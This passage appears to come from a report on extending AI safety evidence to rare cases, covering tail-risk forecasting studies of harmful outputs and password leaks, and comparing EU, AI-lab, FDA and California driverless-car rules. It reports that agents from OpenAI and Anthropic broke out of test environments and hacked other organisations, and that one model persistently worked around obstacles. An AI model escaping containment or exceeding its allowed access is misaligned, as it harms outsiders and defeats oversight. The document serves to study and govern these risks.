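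Jones and colleagues fit a line of this kind to the ten riskiest requests in a test set and extend it to a larger number of requests. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In one experiment, they had a model write requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and measured the probability that Claude models would give a particular harmful answer.

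When 900 requests were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. The method was also used to forecast when different standing instructions would make a model choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

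The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test set contained. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they didn't check this because it would have required millions or billions of requests. They also assumed that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source. The method therefore extends evidence to more cases in the same setting, not to a new setting.

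*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two conditions for an accurate forecast. The riskiest cases beyond the test set must continue to follow the line fitted to the test results, and the test set must include the kinds of request that carry the highest risk. Suppose one request in 100 million belongs to a kind that usually makes a model comply when it should refuse. A million test requests would probably include none of that kind, so the line would describe only the other kinds. Ten billion real requests would include about 100.

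The forecast was also tested on real user messages from WildChat that had been labeled toxic. Each message was scored by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a minor failure, but the result shows that the forecast can be too low even when the setting doesn't change.

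They address this by training the model so that its risks follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on leading models. A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they sampled longer replies to look for passwords that leaked after the first word, and found none in the trained models.

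### Making rare failures easier to observe

Estimating the risk of a single request can take thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most predictable reply to each, only 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. With 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

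Importance sampling reduces the number of attempts needed. It samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, created by altering the model's internal activity, and weights each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the estimated risk for the original is one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's internals, and in these experiments it covered only single replies, so it isn't yet a test for agents.

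The same experiments show how unreliable testing a single wording can be. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the model Phi-4 had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was about 1 in 670.

Outside evaluators often can't alter a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then the probability of an extremely long reply is one in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts close to those that produced the longest replies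 so far.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 replies to estimate some probabilities. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and real users would write different ones, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often something will happen in real use.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also be falsely reassuring. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods failed to find any input that caused the event and returned an estimate of zero. Another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how much harm each kind of error would do, and one that overestimates may be preferable when missing a real danger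 would be catastrophic. They tested only very small models, with one to four layers, where they could check the estimates against known probabilities.

The coding company could measure near misses by running each of its 200 pilot tasks 100 times on copies of the files. That would show which tasks occasionally lead to a serious failure, even if every first attempt went well. But these 20,000 runs would be much weaker evidence than runs of 20,000 different tasks, because they would cover only 200 situations.

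## What do current rules accept as similar enough?

The coding company wrote its own similarity argument, chose its own discount weight and decided whether the result was good enough. Developers don't always have that freedom. Rules for general-purpose AI models, medical software and driverless cars all let a developer reuse older evidence, but they differ in how they define similarity and who checks it.

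### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act.

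The Code's safety chapter requires companies to consider four risks for every model it covers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. A company can do less work on one of these risks if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the conditions. An older model can serve as the reference if:

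- it was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
- the company knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies), affordances (such as access to tools) and safeguards, which the Code takes for granted with a company's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

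The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if:

- the company doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different scenario in which the risk could arise;
- its scores on light benchmarks of general ability, and of ability relevant to the risk, are no higher than the reference model's, ignoring negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

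The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

If a model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside testing of that risk before release. After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study the risk. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company doesn't have to write the updated reports otherwise required every six months for its most capable models. The company still has to assess the risks itself and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions.

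The requirement about scenarios addresses situation similarity, although it depends on what the company can foresee. The rules are weaker on response similarity. The required benchmarks measure what a model can do, but for its behaviour the company only has to know of no relevant difference, and it may know of none because it hasn't looked hard. For example, OpenAI's long-running model differed from earlier models in how persistently it worked around obstacles, and a light benchmark of ability might not have shown that.

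The conditions cover exposure similarity less clearly. They mention affordances for the reference model but omit them from the list of differences that could disqualify the new one. If a new model had the same scores as the old one but could also make payments, the company could catch the problem only by foreseeing a new scenario or recognising "other reasonable grounds" for concern.

Other parts of the chapter partly fill this gap. A company must update its safety report if a model gets new tools, if its use changes materially, or if something undermines the external validity of its tests (how well they represent behaviour elsewhere). When the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for accepting the risks, much like the coding company's rule for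 withdrawing its claim.

Another difficulty is that a model already on sale in July 2025 can qualify as the reference model without having gone through the chapter's assessment. This probably matters less for new flagship models, which usually score well above models from 2025. The provision is more useful for smaller or cheaper models.

Small changes can also add up. If each new model became the reference for the next, ten successive increases of 2% would raise a score by 22%. The chapter doesn't explicitly require a comparison with the original model, so preventing such a cumulative increase depends on how strictly the company and the AI Office interpret "minor" and "material".

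### Do the rules cover testing?

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies at all before a model reaches the public. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations, the AI Office asked both companies for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient. Constantin also reports lawyers' view that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Euronews had earlier raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

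The other view is that a company can break its duty to assess risk even while doing research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as failing to assess risk during internal research. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

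The Code's wording favours a broad duty. It calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development before release, and it defines "use" to include use by the developer. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it helps companies follow. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission may have no power to fine a company for running them badly.

It makes sense to exempt research, because developers can't be expected to complete a risk assessment before running the tests that supply its evidence. But a claim that a test environment will contain a new model is an extrapolation, usually from models that stayed inside earlier environments. If the claim is wrong, the people harmed may have nothing to do with the test. Requiring developers to justify only the containment would leave most research unaffected while covering the part that can harm outsiders.

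### When AI companies reassess their own models

The chapter requires companies to choose trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life, based for example on time, computing power, user access or affordances. METR (2025) has published a template that companies can adapt for their safety frameworks, with a section on similarly safe or safer models. Companies still set most of their trigger points themselves.

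The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies when a significant change in deployment, such as letting the public download a model, means earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. It can also cover major agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

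Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. This meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. The policy also required a full assessment once six months' worth of improvements from further training and similar methods had accumulated. Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. The EU's conditions don't clearly prevent this.

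Anthropic relied on this policy in August 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4.1. The company concluded that the model was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so the policy didn't require a full assessment, but it ran a smaller set of tests anyway. Claiming situation similarity was reasonable because the new model was replacing a very similar one in the same products. The tests gave some direct evidence about response similarity. But effective compute doesn't measure exposure, so if customers had started leaving the new model to work alone for hours, the capability comparison would have given no evidence of how it behaved in that setting.

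Of these triggers, only OpenAI's explicitly names a change in deployment. The other two work well when risk grows mainly with capability, as it does when a model helps someone make a weapon. They are less suited to misbehaviour by agents, where the same model can become riskier because nobody is checking its work. Under these policies, the company also decides whether to accept its own similarity claim.

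### Medical software that changes after approval

Makers of medical software face a similar problem whenever they retrain an AI product that the FDA has already authorised. In the past, a significant change usually required a new application. Since the law changed in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

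The FDA finalised its guidance on AI software in December 2024. Under this guidance, a manufacturer should describe its planned changes, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the product within its intended use.

Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans and detects 95% of cases on the scanners used in its original tests. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Its maker plans to add a new scanner, and the authorised plan requires the program to detect at least 90% of cases in a test with that scanner. The task, patients and users stay the same.

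A program that detects only 80% of cases on the new scanner would pass a 20-case test about 21% of the time, but a 200-case test less than 0.1% of the time. So the FDA has to judge the test as well as the proposed change before it authorises the plan.

This approach handles response similarity better than the EU's conditions do, because the manufacturer measures the changed product's performance against a limit chosen in advance. The fixed intended use does much to preserve situation similarity. Exposure is less certain to stay similar, since doctors may come to rely on the program more heavily even if its intended use doesn't change.

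A general-purpose model can't copy this arrangement directly, because it has no narrow intended use. But a company could write such a plan for one product. The coding company might get approval in advance to raise its assistant's limit from 50 steps to 100 if a pilot of a stated size produced no more than a stated number of failures. That approval wouldn't cover giving the assistant access to live databases.

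### Driverless cars and the freeway

California permits driverless cars by operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work. These include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. To get a permit to offer rides to the public, a manufacturer must identify this domain and certify to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its vehicles meet safety requirements.

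This is the most explicit treatment of situation similarity among these standards, but a domain can still be very broad. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all road types, including freeways, at every speed limit and time of day. It includes rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The category "freeways" includes both an open freeway and one closed for repairs, just as "destructive commands" includes both deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database.

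Testing a car throughout a domain may give it little experience of the domain's rarer conditions. The California DMV (2025) has proposed requiring most manufacturers to complete 50,000 autonomous test miles across the intended domain before applying to deploy. A car that had injury crashes at the human rate Waymo uses for comparison, 3.91 per million miles, would have a more than 80% chance of driving that far without one. It might also encounter very few closed freeways.

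Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had far more experience than that. By September 2026, it had calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

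Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 in California on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

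The 82% reduction and the hazard can both be real. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets. Its method for the figures up to March 2026 excludes freeways from the human benchmark, so those figures can't show whether Waymo is safer than people on freeways.

Reweighting Waymo's results for the mix of crashes on freeways would probably give a smaller advantage, even if its cars drove equally well there. In the data to March, almost two-thirds of the reduction came from crashes between vehicles at intersections and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, all of which are uncommon on freeways. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which do happen on freeways.

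The average would not have included the November incidents either, because it covers only crashes that injure someone, and Waymo said that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car can drive among construction workers many times before it hits one, so such near misses are a warning about a particular kind of situation, even though they don't change the injury rate.

Even if some freeway crashes had occurred, they might have barely changed an average over so many miles. If 10 million of the 271 million miles had been on freeways, and injury crashes had been five times as common there as on Waymo's other roads, the overall reduction against the same benchmark would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Feng Guo, a Virginia Tech statistician quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International, argues that safety assessment "must be context-specific", with separate attention to different regions,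 kinds of road and times of day.

The same data give better support for extending Waymo's service to another city. Its injury-crash rate ranged only from 0.57 to 0.93 per million miles across five areas, while the human rate ranged from 2.03 to 7.25. Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable to new environments, and its record on surface streets supports that. The company also validates its system in each new area before removing the human driver. But similar results across areas don't show that the system would be as safe on freeways.

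Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars responded to construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The November closure incident happened despite those corrections and earlier restrictions. By then, the state had reason to doubt both the original approval and Waymo's evidence that it had fixed the problem.

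Waymo hasn't shown that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, and the evidence from surface streets can't establish that they are. If Waymo had shown this, it would have a good objection to taking its cars off the freeway, because people also drive into construction zones and more passengers may end up riding with worse drivers. Until it does, the state is comparing a known, repeated hazard with an unproven benefit.

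### When the similarity claim proves wrong

These standards differ most in what happens after someone discovers a mistake.

| Standard | Who makes the case for similarity, and to whom | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company, to the AI Office | If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped |
| AI companies' own policies | The company, to itself | The company reassesses the model and decides what to do |
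| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer, to the FDA in advance | A change that fails its test doesn't go ahead under the plan |
| California's driverless permits | The manufacturer, to the state | The state can remove part of the domain until the manufacturer provides new evidence |

The FDA's approach can stop a bad change before it reaches patients, but only if the planned test can detect the problem. If the test leaves out the patients most at risk, the manufacturer can follow the plan exactly and still release a worse product.

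Six days after the closure incident, California stopped Waymo from driving on freeways, where the problem had appeared, but let it continue on surface streets, where it had far more evidence. Waymo chose to suspend freeway rides in other states as well. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. California imposed this requirement only after workers on Route 101 had been exposed to the hazard.

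The EU's six-month deadline for finishing skipped tests is long enough that a company might replace a model before the tests are due. OpenAI, for example, released four versions of GPT-5 in about seven months. Even before the deadline, if the company finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, the Code requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, or to add safeguards, and then to assess the risks again. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role.

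Under its own policy, a developer can act faster than any regulator, since it can switch off a feature within minutes. But switching it off loses the company money, and the company may not have to convince anyone else before switching it back on. California's order took that decision away from Waymo. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be an outside body that could suspend unattended work while still allowing supervised work, and would require new evidence from unattended work before lifting the suspension.
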